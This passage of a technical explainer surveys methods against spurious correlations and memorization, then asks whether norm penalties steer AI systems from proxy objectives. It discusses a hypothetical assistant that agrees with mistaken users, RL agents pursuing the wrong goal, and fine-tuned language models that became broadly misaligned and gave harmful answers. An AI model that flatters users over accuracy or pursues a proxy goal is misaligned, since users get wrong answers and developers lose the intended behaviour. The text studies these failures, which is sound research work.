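With so little data, discarding any of it is costly, and weighting may be better. Stromberg and colleagues compared the two for a last layer with fewer parameters than examples. As before, δ is the number of parameters per example and π is the minority class's share. In their model, the best weights give both classes an error of

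Q( s²√(1 − Δ) / √(Δ + s²) ), with Δ = δ/(4π) + δ/(4(1 − π)),

where s is the distance of each class's center from zero, and Q(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds z. Discarding majority examples until the classes are balanced gives the same formula with Δ = δ/(2π), which is larger. For s = 2, a 20% minority and one parameter for every five examples, the error is 5.5% with weights and 9.1% with discarding.

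This is the opposite of what Sagawa and colleagues found in large networks, and the difference comes from whether the trained weights can fit all the data. Real last layers seem to be effectively smaller than their parameter counts. Stromberg and colleagues found that 3 directions captured 99% of the variation in their CelebA features. A last layer can still memorize through the remaining directions, but only with large weights, which a penalty discourages. Stromberg and colleagues balanced classes rather than groups, so their experiments don't show directly how well weighting handles a spurious attribute.

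Last-layer retraining also has limits that no penalty can remove. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture instead of shape. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer on images with altered textures, which raised the share of shape-based decisions from 21.4% to 34.0% on images where shape and texture conflict. Training the whole network on the altered images raised it to 81.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined last-layer retraining on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can improve worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

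### Losses that keep group weights effective

Under the logistic loss, a weight of q only shifts an example's margin by log q, which matters less and less as margins grow. Wang and colleagues changed the loss so that it falls more slowly. For a margin m of at least β, their polynomially-tailed loss is

1 / (m − (β − 1))^α,

where α and β are constants. Below β, it can be any convex, decreasing function that joins on smoothly. With β = 1, the tail is simply 1/m^α, and a weight of q turns it into

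q / m^α = 1 / (m / q^(1/α))^α.

The weight now divides the margin instead of subtracting from it, and the effect of a division doesn't fade as margins grow. For a linear classifier on separable data, Wang and colleagues proved that gradient descent approaches the direction that minimizes

Σ qᵢ / mᵢ^α

among weight vectors of length 1 with all margins positive. Unlike the max-margin solution, this direction depends on the weights qᵢ.

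If the examples are nearly orthogonal and have similar lengths, the squared norm is roughly proportional to Σ mᵢ², where mᵢ is the margin of example i. Minimizing the weighted loss for a fixed norm then makes each margin proportional to qᵢ^(1/(α+2)), where qᵢ is the example's weight. With α = 1 this is a cube root, so an example needs 1,000 times the weight of another to get ten times its margin.

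Wang and colleagues also derived a cubic weight, in a theorem about imbalanced classes. If one class has τ times as many examples as the other and the classes are far enough apart, weighting the smaller class by about τ³ brings the test error toward zero. In the same setting, the max-margin classifier's error is at least 1/8 if the imbalance is severe. However, the theorem doesn't include a spurious feature.

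The vector-scaling loss, or VS-loss, changes the margins more directly. For an example with margin m in group g, it is

ω_g × log(1 + exp(−Δ_g × m + ι_g)).

Here ω_g is an ordinary weight and ι_g shifts the margin, so the effect of both fades. The multiplier Δ_g has a lasting effect. Gradient descent on a linear model approaches the least-norm classifier that satisfies

m ≥ 1/Δ_g on every training example in group g.

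A smaller Δ_g therefore means a larger margin for that group. *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized* (Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis, 2022) analyzes this loss for data with a core and a spurious feature. It treats examples that follow the correlation as one group and exceptions as another, and sets Δ_g close to the group's share of the training data. On Waterbirds, that would be 0.95 for the examples that follow the correlation and 0.05 for the exceptions, which would make the margins on exceptions 19 times as large.

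They proved that with this choice, under certain conditions on the strength of the features, the worst-group error approaches zero as the number of features grows, no matter how rare the exceptions are. If only ω_g and ι_g differ between groups, the error can stay above a fixed level. The shift still matters at the start of training. With ω_g = 1 and ι_g = −2 log Δ_g, exceptions have larger gradients from the first step, and the proof relies on this balance. It also requires that the core feature be at least as strong as the spurious one and that the number of features exceed roughly the square of the number of examples. Behnia and colleagues tested the loss only on synthetic data.

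The worked example shows why requiring larger margins on minority examples changes what the model learns. If the fit has to reach a score of y on each majority example but 7.2 times y on each minority example, relying on the spurious feature leaves much larger shortfalls to memorize. The least-norm solution therefore puts a weight of zero on the spurious feature and 0.65 on the core feature. It fits the training data perfectly without a penalty and classifies 84% of new examples correctly in every group.

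The right multiple depends on how easily the model can memorize. If we use 19, the ratio of the group sizes, the weight on the spurious feature becomes −1.43. The model then treats the feature as evidence for the opposite class and misclassifies 46% of new majority examples. A multiple of 19 would be right if the model needed almost no weight to memorize, which is close to the case that Behnia and colleagues analyze.

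### Testing these losses on CelebA

Wang and colleagues compared both losses on a 2% sample of CelebA with 3,255 images, 33 of them blond men. They trained a pretrained ResNet-50 without strong regularization or early stopping until it fit all the training data. The test set had equal numbers from each group, and each figure is an average over ten runs:

| Method | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Average accuracy (%) |
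|---|---|---|
| Logistic loss | 43.1 | 79.6 |
| Logistic loss with group weights | 43.1 | 79.3 |
| VS-loss | 51.3 | 82.6 |
| Polynomially-tailed loss with group weights | 53.3 | 82.4 |
| VS-loss with group DRO | 58.2 | 83.2 |
| Logistic loss with group DRO | 60.4 | 84.8 |
| Polynomially-tailed loss with group DRO | 66.5 | 86.7 |
| Logistic loss with subsampling | 72.1 | 82.3 |

Ordinary group weights did not improve worst-group accuracy, while the polynomially-tailed loss raised it by about 10 points. This confirms that weights can affect a network that fits its training data perfectly. Subsampling had the highest worst-group accuracy even though it left only 132 training images. Its standard error was 8.6 points, so its lead over the polynomially-tailed loss with group DRO is uncertain.

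Early stopping also worked better than changing the loss. In a related comparison, networks trained with the polynomially-tailed loss and squared group weights until they fit all the data reached an average accuracy of 82.7%, while networks trained with the logistic loss, normal group weights and early stopping reached 84.9%. Larger margins on 33 blond men can come partly from memorizing those photographs more firmly, which doesn't help with new ones.

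### Using held-out predictions

Memorization hides a network's mistakes on exceptions, but only for examples in its training set. Memorization-aware training, the method that Bayat and colleagues propose, takes advantage of this by using predictions from networks that never trained on the example in question. It works as follows:

1. Split the training data at random into two halves and train a network on each, in a way that encourages reliance on the proxy.
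2. For each training example, take the prediction of the network that did not train on it.
3. Calibrate these predictions by checking how often each predicted label goes with each true label.
4. Train a new network f, adding the logarithm of the calibrated probabilities p to its scores before computing the loss.

The loss on example i is then

cross-entropy( softmax( f(xᵢ) + log p(· | xᵢ) ), yᵢ ).

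If the calibrated probabilities for a photograph of a waterbird on land are 95% landbird and 5% waterbird, the wrong label starts with an advantage of log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, which the new network has to overcome. For a waterbird on water, the right label would start with a similar advantage, so learning about the background does little to lower the loss. The network can lower the loss most by learning what the held-out predictions miss.

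In the linear example where ordinary training had memorized the exceptions, a model trained with the shifted loss used the core feature. On Waterbirds, the method reduced the estimated self-influence of the training images and made it similar for majority and minority groups. This suggests that the network memorized less and no longer memorized mainly the exceptions.

Memorization-aware training, which used group labels only for validation, reached worst-group accuracies of 88.1% on Waterbirds and 90.5% on CelebA. Group DRO, which also used group labels for training, reached 86.5% and 88.3% in Bayat and colleagues' own runs.

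However, these results don't show that the shift works without regularization. The shift adds a fixed amount to the scores, just as ordinary weights do under the logistic loss, so its effect should fade if training continues until the margins are very large. Bayat and colleagues stop training when worst-group accuracy on the validation set no longer improves, which may keep the shift effective.

### Memorization in a few neurons

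A norm penalty acts on the whole network, but if memorization were concentrated in a few neurons, it might be possible to remove it and leave the rest alone. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) looked for such neurons, which they define as convolutional channels, in a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds with average loss. They set to zero the one to three channels with the largest weights or the largest loss gradient for a given group.

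When You and colleagues removed only two channels, training accuracy changed by up to 11.96 points on a minority group, compared with at most 2.15 points on a majority group. The 11.96-point change matches 22 of the 184 landbirds on water. Replacing the selected channels with small random values had a similar effect, and accuracy still changed more on the minority group when they removed ten channels.

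But this network had not memorized most of its exceptions in the first place. It correctly classified only 47.8% of the landbirds on water and 69.6% of the waterbirds on land in its training set. With accuracy this low, many of these images probably lie close to the decision boundary, where any disturbance can change the predictions. That could explain part of the contrast with the majority groups, whose training accuracy was above 97%.

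You et al. found some evidence against this explanation. When they altered the channels, minority accuracy nearly always fell on the training images but stayed relatively stable on test images. If the explanation were right, uncertain test predictions should have changed too, so the channels seem to hold information specific to the training examples. The experiment therefore supports some localized memorization, but it doesn't show that a few neurons account for most of the gap between groups.

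Nanfack and Belilovsky apply the same idea during training in *FairDropout* (2025). Their method reserves some neurons for memorization, while all examples share the rest. Each training example has its own fixed subset of the reserved neurons, which is active only when the network trains on that example. At test time, the method switches off the reserved neurons, so what they memorized can no longer affect predictions. Unlike a norm penalty, the method allows memorization but is designed to confine it to these neurons. It needs no group labels to assign them.

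### Costs and recent accuracies

The methods differ in how much labeling and computation they need:

| Method | Group labels used to fit the model | Training required |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO with a strong penalty | All training examples | One full run for each setting tried |
| Group subsampling | All training examples | Short runs on a small share of the data |
| Last-layer retraining | A held-out set | One ordinary run, then logistic regression |
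| VS-loss or weighted polynomially-tailed loss | All training examples | One full run for each setting tried |
| Memorization-aware training | None | Two networks on half the data each, then a full run |

Last-layer retraining takes the least compute of any way to fix an existing network. After computing the features once, Kirichenko and colleagues could retrain the last layer on 1.2 million images in minutes on a single GPU. They also argue that anyone with group-labeled data should use it to fit the model, not just to choose settings.

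Recent papers still compare methods by whether they need group labels or extra training. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts methods by whether they use group labels in training, only in validation or not at all. Its own method infers the groups, which takes up to three rounds of training with two phases each. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) also marks which methods need extra training.

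Worst-group accuracies on the four most common benchmarks, in percent, are:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training, from Kirichenko and colleagues | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Group subsampling, from Idrissi and colleagues | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| Memorization-aware training, group labels in validation | 88.1 | 90.5 | 74.6 | 74.0 |
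| Memorization-aware training, no group labels | 88.1 | 89.9 | 73.0 | 68.1 |
| Group DRO, as listed by Kirichenko and colleagues | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |
| Group DRO, from Bayat and colleagues | 86.5 | 88.3 | 73.4 | 73.8 |

The table's most recent figures, for memorization-aware training, date from December 2024. On the image datasets, the best alternatives score slightly higher than both sets of group DRO results. On MultiNLI, none reaches the 77.7% that group DRO achieves with early stopping.

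The two sets of group DRO results differ by about four or five points on every dataset except CelebA, so gaps of that size between other methods could come from how each team ran its experiments. The improvement over average-loss training is much larger than five points on the image datasets, but subsampling gained only three points on MultiNLI.

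## Can norm penalties steer AI systems away from proxy objectives?

Suppose developers train an assistant to give accurate answers. In most training conversations, the accurate answer is also the one the user already believes, so an assistant that always agreed with users would earn almost as much reward as an accurate one. Accuracy is the intended objective and agreement is a proxy objective. They lead to different answers only when the user is mistaken, and then accuracy earns more reward. A large network could earn full reward by always being accurate, or by agreeing with users by default and memorizing the training conversations in which agreement lost reward.

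One proposal is to use a strong norm penalty to keep a model from learning to agree and memorizing the exceptions instead of learning to be accurate. Memorizing each exception takes extra weight, so a strong enough penalty might favor accuracy when there are many exceptions.

The group experiments support part of this reasoning, since a strong penalty makes exceptions harder to memorize. But a network can keep relying on the proxy and get the exceptions wrong, as it did under average-loss training on Waterbirds. Whether a penalty steers a system away from the proxy therefore depends largely on whether the training data contain cases that separate the proxy from the intended objective, and on whether developers know which cases those are.

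### From groups to objectives

The intended objective corresponds to the core feature, the proxy objective to the spurious feature, and the separating cases to the minority group. Applying results about classifiers to objectives is an inference, but reinforcement learning has a formal version of the same setup. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level "distinguishing" if some policy that is optimal for the proxy does much worse than it could on the true goal. A share α of the training levels is distinguishing, as is a larger share β of the levels the agent meets after training. α corresponds to the minority share p in the earlier worked example.

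Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward favors the true goal in the levels that distinguish it from the proxy, but acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such rare cases. If raters also reward the assistant for agreeing with mistaken users, the intended objective doesn't fit the training data, and a penalty doesn't push the network toward it.

The norm comparisons from the earlier sections suggest two different answers to how many separating cases the proposal would need. If the network can determine exactly what the intended objective requires, the norm needed for that objective is fixed, while the norm needed for the proxy grows with each separating case. In the linear data of Puli and colleagues, with a spurious feature 10 times larger than the core feature and 10,000 noise features, using the core feature alone requires a smaller norm than using the proxy after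 roughly 2,500 separating cases, however large the training set is.

But the assistant may be able to identify a user's beliefs exactly while only roughly estimating what is true. The core feature is then noisy, as in the worked example, where relying on the proxy required less memorization than relying on the core feature until exceptions reached 14.6% of the data. Collecting more data with the same mix wouldn't change that.

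### When developers know the separating cases

The proposal is most likely to work when developers can identify the separating cases and give them more weight. In the worked example, group weights and a strong penalty together removed most of the error on new minority examples. For the assistant, the penalty would similarly keep the network from canceling the extra weight by memorizing those conversations. Subsampling or last-layer retraining on balanced data might work as well, as they did on the image benchmarks.

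However, if developers write all the separating cases in a similar style, the network can learn to recognize that style and may not have to memorize the cases one at a time.

We can represent this possibility in the worked example by adding a marker feature. The marker equals the label y on the 50 minority examples and zero on the other 950. A weight of 1 on the spurious feature and 2 on the marker gives every training example a score of y, with a squared norm of 5. Without the marker, the least-norm fit had a squared norm of about 160. A norm penalty would therefore strongly favor using the marker, and upweighting the minority examples wouldn't help, because the model already fits them. The model would misclassify every new minority example that lacked the marker. Similarly, the assistant would correct mistaken users only in conversations that resembled the developers' examples.

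### When the separating cases are unmarked

Developers may know that some training cases distinguish the intended objective from the proxy, but not know which cases those are. They then have to train on average loss or average reward. Under these conditions, a strong penalty did little for the minority group in the worked example. Where a strong penalty helped on CelebA, researchers had used group labels to choose the settings.

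Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin gives a reward. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding the obstacles competently. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

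They then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Randomizing it in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem, and randomizing it in more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 replication, varied the range of coin positions instead, and reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere.

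Diversity helped less in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

None of these results shows what a norm penalty would do. Langosco and colleagues list no L2 penalty among their settings, but an earlier CoinRun experiment included one. OpenAI's *The generalization challenge* reports that when agents were trained on a fixed set of 500 levels, L2 regularization and dropout both noticeably narrowed the gap between performance on training levels and on new ones. But the game, as *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines it, always puts the coin at the far right. An agent that seeks the coin and one that runs to the end would get the same score, so the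 improvement doesn't show which goal the penalty favored.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured the effect of rare distinguishing levels more finely in three small maze games. They varied α, the share of training levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, from 0.001% to 10%. Standard training on randomly drawn levels needed about 10% distinguishing levels to avoid goal misgeneralization in two of the games and about 1% in the third. Below those shares, agents did well on ordinary levels but pursued the proxy on distinguishing ones.

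Their first theorem shows how training can allow this. They scale rewards so that the return on any level lies between 0 and 1. A policy that fails on every distinguishing level but does perfectly on all the others then loses at most α on average. If training stops once a policy is within 1% of the best possible average return, a policy that pursues the proxy can meet that threshold whenever α is 1% or less. The theorem shows that such policies are possible, not that training will produce them.

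This failure doesn't require memorization. Ordinary training drew a new batch of levels at each round, so the agent had little chance to memorize individual exceptions. It failed on them, and the average return hardly changed. The proposal would probably not work here, because it works only by discouraging memorization. The agents resemble the classifiers that did badly on the minority even in training.

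Changing the objective worked better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on levels chosen for high regret, which is the gap between the best possible return on a level and the agent's return. An agent that pursues the proxy has high regret on distinguishing levels. This method resembles group DRO but doesn't require labeled levels. In their second theorem, they prove that a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best possible return on any mixture of levels.

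In practice, the results depended on how well the method could find such levels and measure regret. One version stores high-regret levels and trains on them repeatedly, and a more advanced version also edits stored levels to create similar ones. When the best possible return was calculated exactly, the advanced version avoided goal misgeneralization in all three games at every positive α tested. When the best return had to be estimated from the agent's own play, the advanced version did worse than ordinary training in the most complex game, where the agent had to collect keys to open chests and rarely achieved a high return by chance on the distinguishing levels.

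### When no training case separates the objectives

If every user in the training conversations is right (p = 0), accuracy and agreement always earn the same reward. In the worked example, this corresponds to the spurious feature matching the label on all 1,000 training examples, while the core feature is as noisy as before.

The least-norm fit then has a weight of 0.998 on the spurious feature and 0.001 on the core feature. It relies almost entirely on the proxy because the proxy fits every training example, leaving none to memorize.

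A stronger penalty moves some of the weight to the core feature but never enough. With equal example weights, and expected values for the noise as before, minimizing the penalized loss gives

(weight on spurious feature) / (weight on core feature) = 1 + K, where K = 1/(0.001 + λ).

On a new example where the features disagree, the prediction is right only if the noise in the core feature exceeds K standard deviations in the helpful direction. Since K is always positive, this happens less than half the time:

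| λ | Weight on spurious feature | Weight on core feature | Error on new separating examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.998 | 0.001 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.08 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 84% |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 54% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 50% |

At best, the penalty brings the model to chance accuracy. Group weights can't help either, because there is no minority group to weight.

With other features, the penalty could happen to favor the intended rule. If both features were noise-free and the core feature were twice as large, the least-norm fit would draw 80% of its score from the core feature and classify every separating example correctly. But the penalty would favor the core feature because of its size, regardless of what the developers wanted.

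No choice of penalty can solve this. Suppose one team wants to classify birds and another wants to classify backgrounds, and both use photographs in which every bird matches its background. Their images and labels are identical, so the same training procedure gives them the same network. On a photograph of a waterbird on land, that network can be right for only one team. Information about which rule each team intended must come from a source other than the training data and the norm.

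Real networks do develop preferences in such cases, but the preferences vary with the setup. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent favored color over shape, choosing the gem 89% of the time in mazes where the red line didn't block the way to it. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents to reach objects such as a red cross and found that shape tended to matter more than color.

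Brown and Young also trained agents on one goal and then another. After the second stage, the agents still valued features from the first goal, even when the second goal did not include them. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued the new feature less than they otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the stages could considerably change the agents' final preferences. An account based only on the lowest-norm rule that fits the latest training data would leave out these effects.

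In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind language models, to classify strings of parentheses. Weight decay was one of the variables. Two rules fit all the training data. One accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the other also requires them to nest properly. The test strings had equal numbers but were not properly nested, so the two rules gave opposite answers.

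All the networks classified at least 99% of ordinary validation strings correctly, but they followed different rules on the test strings. Weight decay made runs with the same design agree more. It shifted networks with one or three layers toward the counting rule and two-layer networks toward the nesting rule.

Weight decay also helped the one-layer networks. Without it, 18 of 30 runs classified the test strings by their first symbol, a heuristic that would have failed on the training data. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks learned this heuristic early in training and later suppressed it only on familiar strings. With decay, every one-layer run used the counting rule. A penalty can therefore remove a leftover heuristic while the network's design still determines which of two valid rules it learns.

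This agreement between runs could make the problem harder to notice. When separately trained networks disagree on new inputs, developers have a warning that several rules fit the training data. If weight decay leads all the networks to learn the same proxy, developers lose that warning. This is an inference, since Li and colleagues did not test whether disagreement between runs can reveal the problem.

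Information from outside the original training set can help. The replication *CoinRun* (2023) found that a standard agent reached moved coins in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than a baseline agent's 55.50%, and that it didn't seek them out. A second agent kept learning on levels with moved coins, without reward information, and generalized correctly. It had access to situations in which the two goals required different behavior.

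### What language models show

Norm penalties clearly reduce overfitting in language models that train repeatedly on limited text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models on 200 million tokens (words or parts of words) of web text. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, too many passes through the data or too many parameters eventually increased the loss on new text. They then tuned weight decay together with the learning rate and the number of passes:

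| Parameters | Learning rate | Passes through the data | Best weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.003 | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 0.003 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 |

With these settings, loss on new text fell steadily as the models grew. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay. The product of learning rate and weight decay varied much less across sizes, from 0.0024 to 0.0048.

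Later work also finds a benefit, but only when training repeats data. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) estimates that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cuts the model's overfitting coefficient by about 70%. But when training used each text only once, the stronger decay increased the loss at every compute budget. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) finds that batch size also matters considerably, as does applying weight decay to the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens.

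These studies don't show whether the penalty makes a model more likely to learn the intended rule or a proxy. Kim and colleagues measured loss on new text from the same source as the training text. A proxy that works throughout that source would lower this loss just as the intended rule would. Their better models also did better on standard benchmarks, but those benchmarks don't distinguish a proxy objective from an intended one.

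Research on emergent misalignment is more relevant to this question. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure code, gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. The fine-tuning data contained only code, so they were consistent with both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "behave harmfully".

In 2025 and 2026, Turner, Soligo and colleagues investigated why models learn broad misalignment more easily than narrow misalignment. They trained a narrowly misaligned model by penalizing changes to its behavior in other domains, then compared it with a broadly misaligned one. At equal parameter norm, the broadly misaligned model had the lower training loss. A norm penalty would therefore probably favor broad misalignment over narrow, though this is an inference from the comparison. The behavior penalty that produced the narrow model added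 cases that the original data lacked, where narrowly and broadly misaligned models would behave differently.

Early stopping seems to have a different effect. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code and compared them with the same models fine-tuned on secure code. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became broadly misaligned in both of their runs. In five of the seven runs where misalignment occurred, a version saved earlier in training had at least 90% of the coding skill and no statistically significant misalignment. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the skill by step 8 of 40, just before misalignment appeared.

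These results would be hard to reconcile with the equal-norm comparison if early stopping always favored the rule with the smaller norm, as people sometimes assume. Training may follow a path that differs from the sequence of least-norm solutions, or broad misalignment may already have been growing but was still too weak for the test to detect.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tried several learning schedules on one narrow fine-tuning task and found no strong runs that were better aligned overall at a similar or lower training loss. This doesn't necessarily contradict Schreiber and Goldstein, who measured coding skill instead of loss, because a model can have most of the skill while its loss is still falling. Schreiber and Goldstein also used a test for misalignment to choose the stopping point, much as the stopping point in the group experiments was chosen with group-labeled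 validation data. Developers who don't know what kind of misbehavior to test for couldn't do this.

### Does a small norm mean a simple objective?

The proposal would have firmer support if small weights always corresponded to simple rules. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a connection of this kind. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) of a function f is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. If a network stores its weights in steps of size δ, the smallest squared norm with which it can compute f is, for very complex functions, approximately

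δ² × K(f) / log₂ K(f).

A function whose shortest program has a million bits would thus need about 50,000 weights of the smallest nonzero size.

This result helps the proposal only if the intended objective is simpler overall, meaning that its program is shorter than a program for the proxy plus a list of exceptions. Suppose the intended objective takes 10,000 bits more than the proxy, and each exception takes 20 bits to store. The proxy with its exceptions is then shorter until there are about 500 exceptions. "Agree with the user" may be much shorter than any full account of what makes an answer accurate, in which case a preference for simplicity would favor the proxy unless there were many exceptions. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows how to measure the length of such objectives in a real model.

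The theorem also requires networks that apply the same layers repeatedly and can use unlimited memory, conditions that ordinary models don't meet. It describes the best possible solution but doesn't show that training finds it. The penalized solution compresses the data as well as the shortest program does only if the penalty coefficient matches the complexity of the task, so the theorem doesn't support using the strongest possible penalty.

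Optimizers create another gap. Developers usually train language models with AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from Adam's adaptive steps. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, proved that if AdamW converges when each step uses all the data, under certain conditions on its settings, it reaches a point that satisfies the standard optimality conditions for minimizing the loss subject to

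largest absolute weight ≤ 1/λ.

This limits each weight separately instead of penalizing the sum of their squares. The limit is 10 with the usual λ = 0.1 and about 0.31 with λ = 3.2.

Such a limit can affect memorization very differently than an L2 penalty does. Suppose a network memorizes an example through 10,000 small features, each of size 0.01. Moving the score by 1 takes a weight of 0.01 on each feature, far below either limit. The squares of these weights sum to 1, so the L2 penalty would be the same as for a single weight of 1 on a shared feature. The limit at λ = 3.2 would allow the memorization but not the single large weight. So strong weight decay under AdamW could, in principle, restrict a general rule that relies on a few large weights before it restricts memorization spread across many small ones. This is an inference from the theorem, and practical training runs use small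 batches and may stop long before convergence.

Normalization layers weaken the link further, because shrinking the weights that feed them changes the effective learning rate more than it limits what the network can compute.

Fine-tuning also changes what a small norm means. A common method, which Schreiber and Goldstein used, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Shrinking the added weights moves the model back toward its behavior before fine-tuning, so a norm penalty favors whichever objective requires the smallest change to the model. That helps if the model already represents the intended objective well, but if earlier training has made the proxy easier to use, the penalty will tend to preserve the proxy.

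Norm penalties are most relevant to fine-tuning with repeated passes over a small dataset, which can bring the loss close to zero, as in the group experiments. Pretraining on vast amounts of text usually ends with a loss well above zero, so the model hasn't memorized every exception and a penalty aimed at memorization has less to prevent. During fine-tuning, developers can also add cases that separate the proxy from the intended objective and give those cases more weight.
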